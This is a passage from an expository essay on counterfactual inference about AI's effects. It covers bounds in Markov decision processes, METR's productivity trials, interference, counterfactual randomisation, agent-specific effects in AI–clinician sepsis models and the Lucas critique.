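Factual records can sometimes reveal an interaction between the action and the disturbance, but they can't show that the interaction is small. A motor fault that scales the command makes outcomes more scattered under large commands than under small ones, which an analyst can notice. But in the mirror model, the scores are equally scattered under both actions even though the ratio is 4. To show that the interaction is small, an analyst needs to know where the disturbance enters, have a simulator, or be able to try two actions while the same disturbance lasts.

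All of these tests used simulated machines, and a clinician's choice may not meet the conditions. Suppose that clinicians prescribe a drug in 80% of cases when the AI recommends it and in 50% when it does not, and that a recommendation never deters a clinician from prescribing. The recommendation then changes the decision in 30% of cases and makes no difference in the rest, depending on what the clinician was already inclined to do. For a clinician who followed the recommendation, the rule estimates the decision without it as 1 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 of a prescription, though the true value is either 1 or 0. The interaction ratio is 0.84, which is barely better than ignoring what the clinician did. If a fifth of clinicians would prescribe the drug only when the AI does not recommend it, the same prescribing rates give a ratio of 2.4. As with the two treatments, we cannot tell from those rates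 which case is real.

A yes-or-no decision is more like the contact between the robot and the block than the drift of a boat, because it has no short time step over which both influences become small. The effects of the recommendation and the clinician's own judgment may add up in how inclined the clinician is to say yes, but the records contain only the decision. Another condition is that the world model has access to everything that influenced the logged actions, apart from pure chance, and this is also doubtful. In the paper's example of a violation, a skipper feels the current and steers against it. A clinician who reacts to how ill the patient looks does much the same.

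### Why bounds widen over many steps

Instead of choosing an assumption, researchers can carry the bounds through the whole calculation. Lally and colleagues do this for Markov decision processes, which model a system that moves between states step by step, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action taken. A typical use is modeling a patient with sepsis, whose condition and treatment change from hour to hour.

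Searching through all the compatible models is impractical. The background factor at each step needs one value for every way of assigning a next state to each state-action pair. With only 10 states and 2 actions, there are 20 pairs and therefore 10²⁰ values. Lally and colleagues prove that exact formulas can replace the search. For a single step with two outcomes and no further assumptions, their formulas reduce to the bounds on h above.

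Bounds on the probability of an outcome can widen quickly when steps are combined. Suppose that a patient would have recovered only if ten steps had all gone well, and that each step has a counterfactual probability between 0.8 and 1. Multiplying these gives a chance of recovery between 0.11 and 1, which excludes very little. Many single steps have much wider intervals. In a navigation task with very unpredictable moves, the average interval for one step was 0.65 wide. Adding stability and counterfactual monotonicity reduced it only to 0.55, and in a sepsis simulator the width stayed at 0.14. Lally and colleagues take this as a sign that their assumptions exclude few models. It also means that, in these tests, the assumptions did little to stop the bounds from widening.

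Wide bounds can still guide a decision. Lally and colleagues looked for treatment plans with the best result under the least favourable compatible model. In the sepsis simulator, these plans had an average worst-case value of 1,660 points, compared with −85 for plans based on a Gumbel-max model. Yet the Gumbel-max model had done well in a navigation task when the researchers used it to estimate a new policy's average result from records of an old one. That success was not evidence that its counterfactuals were correct, because averaging over what happened gives interventional quantities, on which all the compatible models agree.

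These bounds take the probabilities of each step as known. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, drop that condition and estimate the probabilities from recorded runs, again assuming stability and counterfactual monotonicity. One of their tests shows what more data can achieve. The true average value of a policy in a navigation task was 333, and the table gives the average bounds on its counterfactual value:

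| Information about the probabilities | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 recorded runs | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 recorded runs | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 recorded runs | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

The interval shrinks from 215 points to 148 as the records grow a hundredfold, but it cannot shrink below 138 points, its width when the probabilities are known exactly. Those 138 points come from not knowing which causal model is true. This gap also matters for deciding which actions to blame. Lally and colleagues computed how many actions in a failed run would have had to be different to secure a given result, and the Gumbel-max model often underestimated that number.

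### When data can refute a counterfactual map

So far the trials have recorded only an action and an outcome for each patient. Suppose that a blood test before treatment shows whether a patient's U is above or below one half. Under a, patients with low U get low scores in both models. Under a′, they get low scores in the same-score model and high scores in the mirror model, so a trial that recorded the blood test would quickly show which model is wrong. A test that showed only whether U is close to the middle of its range would not help, because reversing the range would leave both groups unchanged and the two models would still predict the same trial data.

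*Symmetries of Counterfactuals* (Braun, Daoud and Peña, 2026) generalises this idea. A counterfactual map is a rule that converts a person's outcome under one treatment into the outcome the same person would have had under another. Braun and colleagues assume that the recorded traits are related to the outcome only through the background factors, and that among people with the same traits the treatment does not depend on those factors. Researchers can test a proposed model by using it to infer each person's background factors from their outcome. Within every group of people with the same traits, the inferred factors must have the same distribution under both treatments. If they do not, the map is wrong. The theorem states that this condition holds exactly when some model with that map fits all the data.

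A map that passes the test may still be wrong, because it can differ from the true map by any transformation that leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged in every group, as the mirror does with the uninformative blood test. The more the groups differ, the fewer such transformations exist, and with enough sufficiently different groups, only the true map passes. If the traits carry no information about the background factors, no such test is possible for the standard families of maps, and with two or more outcome measures, every counterfactual outcome is compatible with the data.

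Braun and colleagues tried the test on a trial in which 532 people with HIV received the drug zidovudine and 522 received it together with didanosine. The outcomes were the counts of two types of immune cell, CD4 and CD8, after 20 weeks, and the counts before treatment divided the patients into nine groups. Three standard ways of constructing a counterfactual map all passed. The test overwhelmingly rejected a fourth map, a mirror image made to fit the overall results of both arms equally well. To see how large an error the test could catch, the researchers also rotated the inferred background factors in one arm. The test missed rotations of up to 10 degrees, caught most at 15 degrees and caught all from 30 degrees upwards. The differences between the three standard maps are as hard for the test to detect as a rotation of less than 7 degrees, so the trial could not have separated them. All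 three maps predict that the combination would raise the CD4 count in almost every patient. For the few patients with many CD4 cells and few CD8 cells, though, one map predicts that the CD8 count would rise and another that it would fall.

The test assumes that the earlier cell counts affect the later ones only through the patient's underlying immune state. If they also do so by another route, a wrong map could pass the test or a correct one could fail it. The theorem also requires the outcome to reveal the background factors completely. A pair of cell counts might do that, but a death does not, since many different combinations of hidden factors can lead to death.

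For deaths, recorded traits can still narrow the bounds, sometimes by a lot. Suppose that patient A had died in a perfect trial of the drug in the medical model. Given the overall survival rates of 25% with the drug and 40% without it, the chance that A would have lived untreated is between 20% and 53%. But everyone with high blood pressure in that model survives on the drug, so A did not have it. Among patients without high blood pressure, the trial would show 1.6% surviving with the drug and 30.7% without it. Since almost everyone in this group dies on the drug, the chance that A would have lived untreated must be close to the group's untreated survival rate, and the interval shrinks to between 29.5% and 31.2%. The full set of equations gives 30%.

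## What experiments can measure

A perfect trial of the drug would show that patient A's chance of surviving untreated is within about a percentage point of 30%. Real trials of AI systems are messier, partly because people used to an AI system dislike working without it. A successful trial estimates how a group of people would have fared, on average, without the AI. The hospital could estimate this by flipping a coin for each patient to decide whether the clinician sees the AI's recommendation, then comparing survival in the two groups.

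### Programmers with and without AI

In the first half of 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial of this kind with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. If they could, they chose their own tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. For comparison, on the other tasks they had to avoid generative AI but could still look things up online.

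The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was available, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Almost everyone had expected the opposite:

| Who made the estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers, after the trial | 20% shorter |
| Economists | 39% shorter |
| Machine learning experts | 38% shorter |
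| Measured in the trial | 19% longer |

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they were wrong about the difference in time between working with AI and working without it, and they had little chance to find this out in their daily work because they did each task only once.

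The 19% slowdown is an average, so AI could still have saved hours on some of the tasks. It also measures the effect of being allowed to use AI, because developers didn't use it in about 16% of the AI-allowed tasks that had labelled screen recordings. Randomising 246 tasks doesn't make the two groups identical, and the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by forecasts made before the coin flip. Comparing average times directly gives a slowdown of 34%, and correcting for the difference in difficulty reduces it to 19%.

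The first trial's result is now out of date as a measure of what AI does for programmers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger and calls its data an unreliable signal.

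The problem was the comparison group, because more developers than before refused to take part rather than do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR that they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. This had also happened on a smaller scale in the first trial. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* describes a participant not wanting to risk a "no AI" result on important or daunting tasks.

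When developers hold back tasks before the coin flip, the comparison stays fair, but only for the remaining tasks, where they expect AI to matter least. Dropping a task after the coin flip is worse, because the two groups then no longer contain the same kinds of work. Some developers did this too, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. Task times had also become hard to measure, since people who use AI agents often work on something else while the agent runs.

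One remedy is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster. METR randomly gave them one of two models, Fable 5 or the earlier Opus 4.6. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody could pick an easier task, but the baseline had also changed from no AI to an earlier model, so the pilot doesn't measure how the same people would have done without AI. Claims that AI harmed someone often need that no-AI baseline, which gets harder to observe as fewer people are willing to work without AI.

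### Effects on people outside the comparison

METR counted the time that developers spent on their own tasks, so the 19% excludes the time of the other developer who usually reviewed the finished code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied work records from 718 firms and found that after firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to revisions more often. Coding became more productive, but the firms' output did not rise in proportion. Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI at different times rather than randomising adoption, which requires assuming that the firms would otherwise have developed alike.

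Statisticians call it interference when one person's outcome depends on what is done to others. It undermines a trial that randomises individuals because the treatment also affects the control group. Suppose that 100 people are looking for work and there are 50 vacancies. Half the people, chosen at random, receive coaching from an AI system. Thirty of the coached people find a job, compared with 20 of the others, so the trial shows a gain of 20 percentage points, from 40% to 60%. But without the AI, 50% of each group would have found work. The coaching raised the coached group's employment rate by 10 points, lowered the other group's by 10, and left total employment unchanged. The trial cannot reveal the five people who lost out, because they are in the group that is supposed to represent the world without AI.

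The same thing could happen in the hospital if a clinician who sees the AI's advice for some patients starts to prescribe differently for the rest. An experiment that assigns each patient by coin flip would then understate the AI's effect.

Experiments can get round this by randomising whole groups that have little to do with each other. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) did this in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, a study of a French programme that helped young, educated people find jobs. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible job seekers to help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then randomly chose who would get help within each market. This let them compare job seekers without help in partly treated markets with job seekers in markets where nobody got any. After eight months, people in the programme were more likely to have a stable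 job than those outside it, but part of this gain came from jobs that eligible people without help would otherwise have got, especially where jobs were scarce. The gains also faded with time, and the net benefit was very small. An ordinary trial in a single city would have missed the displacement and made the programme look better than it was.

Interference can also make a programme look worse than it is. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households across 653 randomised villages in rural Kenya. The money amounted to over 15% of the local economy. Households and firms that received nothing also gained substantially, because the recipients spent the money nearby, and every dollar transferred raised local economic activity by about $2.50. Anyone who compared recipients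 with their neighbours would have subtracted the neighbours' gains from the programme's effect. Interference can therefore bias an individual-level trial in either direction.

Randomising whole markets or villages works as long as most effects stay inside them. An AI model released everywhere at once can affect prices, news and elections even where hardly anyone uses it, leaving no unaffected region to serve as a control group. Researchers can compare the world before and after the release, but they then need a model of what would have happened without it.

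METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. No copy of Anthropic without AI exists, so METR compared the company's progress with its earlier pace. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. But the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Those companies also use AI in their research, so their progress can't show how fast Anthropic would have moved without it. Readers also can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found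 most informative.

### Keeping the choice that the coin would have erased

Assigning a drug by coin flip also hides what the doctor would have decided. Questions about harm often concern people whose doctors chose to treat them, and an ordinary trial can't identify which participants those would have been.

*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) shows that experiments can sometimes measure counterfactual quantities. Its method, counterfactual randomisation, comes in two forms. In the simpler one, the experimenter records the treatment a unit would naturally choose, then randomises the treatment it actually receives. For example, each doctor would write down which treatment they intend to give, and a coin flip would then determine which one the patient gets.

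In the medical model from the first section, doctors would write "drug" for 29% of patients. Within this group, 60% of those left untreated after the coin flip survive, compared with 74% of those who get the drug. The earlier algebra also gave 60%, but it relied on having only two options. With three treatments, it has one equation and two unknowns, while the answer can still be read directly from the results for patients grouped by written intention. The method requires that doctors write down what they would really have done and that writing it down doesn't affect outcomes.

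Recording a person's intention can also be useful because it carries information about hidden factors. Raghavan and Bareinboim imagine someone who wants to limit her time on a social media platform, which exploits her moods to keep her online. Each evening she uses it on her phone or her computer. In their simulation, she stays within her limit on 65% of days if she follows her inclination, and on 70% if she ignores it and always uses the device that is better on average. She reaches 75% if she notes her inclination, randomises her device for a while, and learns which device works best for each inclination. She reaches 80% if she also first logs in on a randomly chosen device to see which advertisements appear, before randomising the device she goes on to use.

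### Changing what one mechanism perceives

The other form of counterfactual randomisation leaves the natural choice in place and changes only how one part of the system perceives it. Raghavan and Bareinboim's example is an AI system that issues speeding tickets from traffic camera footage. Auditors suspect that the system penalises certain car colours. This would be unfair if the AI reacted to the colour itself, but not if colour affected tickets only because pedestrians and other drivers react to a red car in a way that changes its speed.

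An experiment that gave drivers cars of random colours would measure both effects together. Comparing red and blue cars at the same speed would not separate them either. An obstacle on the road can change a car's speed and also show up as a flaw in the video that affects the AI's decision. The auditors need the direct effect of changing blue to red:

P(ticket if the car looks red but moves as a blue car would) − P(ticket if the car is blue)

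The first term describes a car that never existed, and even data from a randomised trial do not determine it. But the auditors can create what the AI would have seen by taking footage of a blue car and recolouring the car red with video-editing software. The recoloured car keeps the speed it had as a blue car. If the AI tickets 5% of blue cars in the original footage and 8% of the same cars recoloured red, the direct effect is 3 percentage points.

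This depends on the edit changing only the colour and leaving no traces the AI could react to. The auditors must also assume that no hidden factor influences both a car's colour and either its speed or the AI's decision. Otherwise the result would hold only for people who drive blue cars.

### Which counterfactuals an experiment can sample

Raghavan and Bareinboim derive a limit on these methods from the assumption that a unit can undergo each causal mechanism at most once. A patient who has taken a drug can't relive the same moment without it. An antidote might reverse the effect, but the patient could have developed a tolerance, so a second attempt amounts to testing a new patient whose hidden traits are unknown.

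Raghavan and Bareinboim derive a test from this. The test is to list every variable in the question, along with everything upstream that it depends on, and note the conditions under which each one is needed. If the same variable appears under two different conditions, no experiment can sample the distribution that answers the question. Otherwise, an experimenter who could alter each input separately could sample it. They call such a distribution realizable.

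Some questions about two different worlds pass this test. In another of their examples, a college uses one model to screen applicants for admission and a second to screen them for financial aid. It wants to know how often an applicant would be admitted under a name that suggests one race and refused aid under a name that suggests another. The college can test this by sending the same CV to both models with a different name on each, because each model has to run only once. In 1,000 simulations, nearly half of the systems trained with ordinary interventional measures of fairness still discriminated by more than 5% on the counterfactual measure, while systems trained on the counterfactual measure itself rarely did. If both models instead worked from a single summary that a clerk had written after seeing the name, the question would fail the test, because the clerk would have to write the summary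 twice, once for each name.

In the hospital, the experimenter can randomise which recommendation the clinician sees while keeping a record of what the AI really recommended. That makes some questions answerable and leaves others out of reach:

| Question | What has to happen more than once | Can an experiment sample it? |
|---|---|---|
| How many patients would live if clinicians always saw "no drug"? | Nothing | Yes, with an ordinary trial |
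| When the AI recommends the drug, how many patients would live if the clinician saw "no drug"? | Nothing | Yes, by recording the AI's recommendation and randomising the display |
| Would a clinician who saw "drug" and prescribed it have done so after seeing "no drug"? | The clinician's decision | No |
| Would a patient who died on the drug have lived without it? | The patient's response | No |

An ethics committee would presumably allow altered recommendations only where both versions are medically defensible.

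Asking clinicians for a decision before they see the recommendation and again afterwards doesn't get around the problem in the third row. By the second decision they have already committed to an answer, so they may be more stubborn than clinicians who read the recommendation first. The experiment would measure how people revise a written plan. The AI is easier to study because it is a program. If its random numbers are saved, researchers can rerun it on the patient's records with one entry changed, so the limit of one run per mechanism doesn't apply to it.

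The last row is the fundamental problem of causal inference. Holland stated it as a basic fact, and Raghavan and Bareinboim prove it as a consequence of their assumption. Observing one patient's outcomes under two treatments always requires running the same mechanism twice, whatever the causal diagram and however finely the experimenter can intervene. According to *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025), counterfactual claims in general "cannot be falsified even via randomized experiments" and rest on the analyst's choices. That is right for the table's last two rows but too pessimistic for the second.

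*A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (Yang and Bareinboim, 2025) uses this boundary to sort assumptions by whether an experiment could refute them. It adds two levels to Pearl's ladder, between doing and imagining. On the lower level, an experimenter can record a variable's natural value and then replace it, but everything that depends on the variable must receive the same replacement. For example, a doctor writes down the treatment she intends to give, and a coin flip determines which one the patient gets. On the upper level, each mechanism that depends on the variable can receive its own value, as the college's two models do. Questions on these two levels need only assumptions that are testable in principle, but a question about patient A requires stronger assumptions that no experiment could refute.

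### What the new data settle and what they only narrow

Experimenters who can collect such data can also use them to work out counterfactuals they did not sample. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an algorithm for this. Given a causal diagram and any mixture of records, trials and counterfactual experiments, the algorithm either expresses the counterfactual in terms of those data or shows that they do not determine it.

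They also prove a limit on what experiments can identify. Lower on the ladder, data from one level can sometimes answer a question from the next. With the right causal diagram, for example, hospital records alone can be enough to determine the effect of a treatment. But at the last boundary, where no experiment could sample a counterfactual even in principle, no combination of possible experiments identifies it unless the analyst adds assumptions about the form of the equations. Whether patient A would have lived is such a question, so better experiments will not narrow the bounds on it to a single number.

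Experiments can narrow the bounds, though. Suppose the AI recommends the drug for a certain group of patients. When clinicians see this recommendation, 20 in 100 of these patients die. When the display shows "no drug" instead, 10 in 100 die. At most 10 of the 20 would have died either way, so at least 10 would have lived had the clinician seen "no drug". The altered display would therefore have had a 50% to 100% chance of saving a patient in this group who died after the clinician saw the AI's real recommendation. If the trial did not record what the AI had recommended, these patients would be mixed with everyone else, and the bounds could be much wider.

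The extra data help when the AI can make three or more different recommendations. If it can only say "drug" or "no drug", ordinary records and an ordinary trial already yield the survival rates in this example, by the same algebra as before. Raghavan and Bareinboim tested a case with more options in a simulated version of the speeding-ticket system with three car colours. Counterfactual data narrowed the interval for the quantity behind the direct effect to a single value, the true one of 0.686. The data also greatly narrowed the interval for the chance that a different colour would have changed the decision in a case whose outcome was already known, but did not reduce it to a single value.

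Recording what a decision-maker intended to do can improve decisions even when there are only two options. In another simulation, a drug rehabilitation programme has to decide who should get counselling, which helps some participants and harms others. Data from a standard trial put the average benefit for all participants between −1.3 and 1.6 on the researchers' scale, so the programme couldn't tell whether to offer counselling. Splitting participants by what staff would have done gave a clear answer. The benefit was between 5.7 and 11.6 for those staff would not have counselled, and between −2.5 and −0.1 for those they would have. The best policy was to reverse the staff's choices, and the programme could adopt it without knowing how counselling would affect any particular participant.

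## How an action's effect passes through other people's choices

No experiment can show what a particular clinician would have decided after a different recommendation, so that decision has to come from a model. The model's equation for the clinician contains a decision rule, which takes information such as the patient's condition and the AI's recommendation and turns it into a choice. The clinician's background factors are anything else that could change the decision, such as tiredness or a similar case the week before.

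In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) build a model of this kind for an AI and a clinician who together treat a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At each step, the AI sees the patient's condition and recommends a treatment. The clinician sees both and accepts or overrides the recommendation. The treatment and chance then determine the patient's condition at the next step. A different first recommendation may therefore change the clinician's decision, and through it the patient's condition and the AI's next recommendation.

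Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient died. The total counterfactual effect of recommending treatment E instead is the change in the patient's chance of survival, calculated with the usual three steps and with the clinician free to respond. This effect can mislead anyone who wants to know whether the AI gave bad advice. If E would have alarmed the clinician into giving a third treatment that works, recommending E would have saved the patient, even if E itself is lethal.

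### Three worlds

An agent-specific effect is the part of an action's effect that passes through chosen decision-makers, here the clinician. Triantafyllou and colleagues compute it from three worlds that share the same background factors:

| World | AI's first recommendation | AI's later recommendations | Clinician's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | whatever the AI would recommend | whatever the clinician would decide |
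| 2 (what happened) | C | as they were | as they were |
| 3 | C | copied from world 2 | copied from world 1 |

The effect through the clinician is the difference in outcome between worlds 3 and 2. Only the clinician's decisions differ between them, and those decisions are the ones that E would have led to. In world 1 the AI reacts to the clinician, who reacts in turn, so the copied decisions include the clinician's responses to the AI's reactions.

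An older method, path-specific effects, compares only two worlds and switches off some of the arrows in the causal diagram. This works for a single step, where the clinician sees E while the patient's outcome still depends on C. It can fail over several steps. For example, suppose a clinician ignores the AI's advice but takes over whenever a patient becomes critical. The AI recommends C on Monday, and the patient declines too slowly to count as critical and dies on Wednesday. Treatment E is worse and would have made the patient critical on Tuesday, but the clinician would then have taken over and the patient would have lived.

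The path method keeps Monday's treatment at C, so the patient's condition on Tuesday stays the same. Since this clinician reacts only to the patient's condition, the method finds no effect through the clinician. Letting the condition change fixes this case, but the method can then attribute the treatment's effect to a clinician who never overrides the AI. World 3 handles both cases. It combines Monday's C with the clinician's takeover on Tuesday, and it is identical to world 2 when the clinician never overrides the AI.

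### Ranking the choices

When the outcome comes more than one step after the action, records and experiments can't determine an agent-specific effect without further assumptions. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume noise monotonicity. For each variable, the analyst ranks the possible values and represents the background factors with a single number. The assumption is that, in any given circumstances, a higher number never leads to a lower-ranked value. This extends rank preservation from patients' outcomes to every variable in the model, including people's choices.

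In the earlier example, clinicians prescribe a drug in 80% of cases with the AI's recommendation and in 50% without it. Under noise monotonicity, no clinician would prescribe the drug only without the recommendation, so 50/80 = 62.5% of those who followed the recommendation would have prescribed it anyway. The two prescribing rates alone allow any share from 37.5% to 62.5%, and noise monotonicity gives the upper end of that range.

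With three or more options, the answer can depend entirely on the ranking. Suppose that clinicians choose as follows after two different recommendations:

| Clinician's choice | After recommendation 1 | After recommendation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | 50% | 20% |
| Vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) | 30% | 30% |
| Ventilation | 20% | 50% |

A clinician saw recommendation 1 and chose vasopressors. If the ranking follows the order of the table, this clinician's background number lies between 0.5 and 0.8, and every number in that range leads to ventilation after recommendation 2. If the ranking puts vasopressors first, the number is below 0.3 and leads to vasopressors after either recommendation. So the clinician would certainly have switched under the first ranking and certainly not under the second. Nobody can observe the ranking, and records cannot identify it, because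 Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that for any ranking, some noise-monotonic model reproduces all the observed frequencies.

One test of how much errors matter used a simulated game in which six players try to spread out evenly over three end points. The estimated effects stayed fairly accurate when the analyst's figure for how often each player moves at random was wrong by up to 5 percentage points. A wrong ranking of the moves could cause large errors, but reversing the correct ranking reduced accuracy only slightly, because a reversed ranking pairs the same choices as the original.

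### The simulated ward

In the sepsis experiments, both the AI and the clinician were computer policies. The AI had learned from a version of the simulator that overstated the benefit of antibiotics and understated the benefit of vasopressors, which gave the clinician reasons to override it. Triantafyllou and colleagues varied the clinician's trust in the AI and collected 100 failed treatments at each level of trust. In these treatments, they found 9,197 alternative decisions, by the AI or the clinician, that would each on its own have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points.

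At a fairly high trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's alternatives had an effect through the clinician of more than 0.75. The clinician's later decisions alone would have achieved most of the improvement that makes these alternatives look like better recommendations. The effect through the clinician shrank as trust grew and reached zero when the clinician always followed the AI, while the path-specific measure stayed above zero.

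Triantafyllou and colleagues did not know the true causal model behind the sepsis simulator, so they chose a ranking and assumed noise monotonicity. The main patterns held under five other randomly chosen rankings. This consistency makes the trend with trust more credible, but it does not verify the figure for any single death.

### Splitting the effect between people and the patient's body

A later paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), divides the total effect into a part that passes through all later decisions and a part that passes through the patient's condition. In one failed treatment, the clinician accepted the AI's advice at step 10 to use ventilation. With vasopressors instead, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of 82%. The calculation has two stages:

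1. Keep the ventilation, but give everyone the later decisions that they would have made after vasopressors. This raises the chance of success from 0 to about 37%, which is 45.6% of the total effect.
2. Replace the ventilation with vasopressors as well. This raises the chance from 37% to 82%, and the increase is the remaining 54.4%.

The two parts always add up to the total, but the split depends partly on which one is changed first. Suppose a patient lives only if both the treatment and the follow-up care change. Changing the follow-up first achieves nothing, so the whole effect is attributed to the treatment. If the treatment is changed first, the whole effect is attributed to the people who provide the follow-up.

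Dividing the first part between the AI and the clinician raises the same problem. Across 8,728 alternative decisions, their separate effects did not add up to their joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95%. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each participant's contribution over every order in which the participants can be added. In the example, this attributes 26.5% of the total effect to the AI's later decisions and 19.1% to the clinician's.

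The paper suggests using these shares to assign blame. A clinician who is new to an AI system may be able to foresee how a treatment affects the patient but not how the AI will respond later. Leaving out the AI's share would give the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10 instead of all of it. That figure is less certain than it looks, because it depends on noise monotonicity and on the Shapley rule. The paper proposes using bounds instead where noise monotonicity is doubtful.

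### When people change their decision rules

So far the clinician's decision rule has stayed fixed while its inputs changed. But people adapt their rules to their circumstances, so a model that fits years of behaviour can still fail when the baseline differs from the conditions in those years.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) criticised how economists used the large economic models of the time to simulate new policies. They fitted equations to the past behaviour of households and firms, then changed the policy variables and left the equations alone. His objection, now known as the Lucas critique, was that the equations summarise decisions that depend on people's expectations, which a new policy gives them reason to change.

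In one of Lucas's examples, firms see their own prices rise but cannot tell at once whether all prices are rising, so they produce more when inflation is higher than they expected. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a percent. If inflation averages 2% and everyone expects that, output will be 1% above trend in years when inflation reaches 4%. If inflation is then held at 4%, the gain disappears once firms expect that rate. A model fitted to the years when they expected 2% wrongly predicts that output will stay 1% above trend for good.

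Lucas concluded that such policy simulations were invalid no matter how well the models fitted the past or forecast the next few quarters. He thought people's responses could become predictable if a new policy was a rule that both the public and forecasters understood.

The critique also applies to the hospital. Clinicians who prescribe a drug 80% of the time when an AI recommends it have learned how far to trust that system. If the baseline is a system that recommends the drug for nearly everyone, they would probably learn to ignore it, and the 80% would no longer hold. The figure is less likely to shift if the baseline changes one recommendation for one patient, because the clinician would have no reason to adopt a new rule. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites a similar argument about small changes in economic policy, which the public may take a long time to notice.

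Economists still disagree about how much the critique matters in practice. According to *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), Rudebusch found in 2005 that it had modest importance for models of monetary policy. Lindé had argued in 2001 that a standard test could not detect the problem in small samples. Estrella and Fuhrer found in 2003 that some models with forward-looking people were less stable across policy changes than simpler models without them.

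A popular remedy is to model people's goals instead of their habits and work out what they would do under each policy. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026), named after a family of economic models that work this way, recommends this for learned world models too, because a network trained under one policy has no data on behaviour under another. But predicting decisions from goals requires an assumption about how people reason. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) points out that economists have often assumed perfect optimisation, which does not match real behaviour. Language models used to simulate people adapt to new policies, but their behaviour varies less than that of real people.

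### One market and two possible rivals

Even perfect knowledge of everyone's goals may not determine what they would have done. Suppose that an AI firm sells a service that is worth 70 to a certain customer. Had the firm stayed out of the market, two rivals would each have had to decide whether to enter. The market has room for one of them:

| | Rival B enters | Rival B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Rival A enters | each loses 5 | A earns 10, B earns 0 |
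| Rival A stays out | A earns 0, B earns 10 | each earns 0 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody could gain by changing only their own. If A enters, B does best to stay out, and A then has no reason to leave. The same holds with the roles reversed. There are thus two equilibria in which exactly one rival enters. (In a third, each enters with a probability of two thirds, which can be left aside here.)

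Rival A's service would be worth 90 to the customer and rival B's would be worth 60. The AI firm's entry harmed the customer by 20 if A would otherwise have entered, and benefited them by 10 if B would have. Even with every payoff known, the verdict depends on which equilibrium would have come about. If both rivals stayed out once the AI firm was there, the actual market provides no evidence of which one would have entered. An analyst could give each rival a 50% chance and report an expected harm of 10 and an expected benefit of 5, but the 50% would need support from evidence other than the payoffs, such as which rival had already hired staff.

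### Identical behaviour, opposite predictions

Usually nobody knows the payoffs either, and economists infer them from what firms do. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2017), in *On the non-identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete games*, show how badly this inference can fail. In their example, two firms decide in each period whether to be active in a market. In the true payoff model, a firm earns 1.2 alone and loses 1.2 when its rival is active too, and entering costs 0.2. In a second model, a firm's payoff is zero unless both firms are active. Both models produce the same behaviour, so no record of the firms' choices could distinguish them. The counterfactual to predict is what happens if the cost of entry rises by 0.25.

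| Probability that a firm enters an empty market | True model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cost rise | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| After it, if the rival's behaviour stays the same | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| After it, once both firms have adapted | 0.634 | 0.516 |

Entry falls in both models if the rival does not react. Once both firms adapt, entry rises in the true model but still falls in the second. A higher cost keeps competitors away in the true model, which makes it more attractive to be the only firm in the market, whereas a firm in the second model earns nothing from being alone. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used the same rule to select an equilibrium in both models, and an equilibrium under one set of payoffs was not an equilibrium under the other, so the difference does not come from having multiple equilibria.

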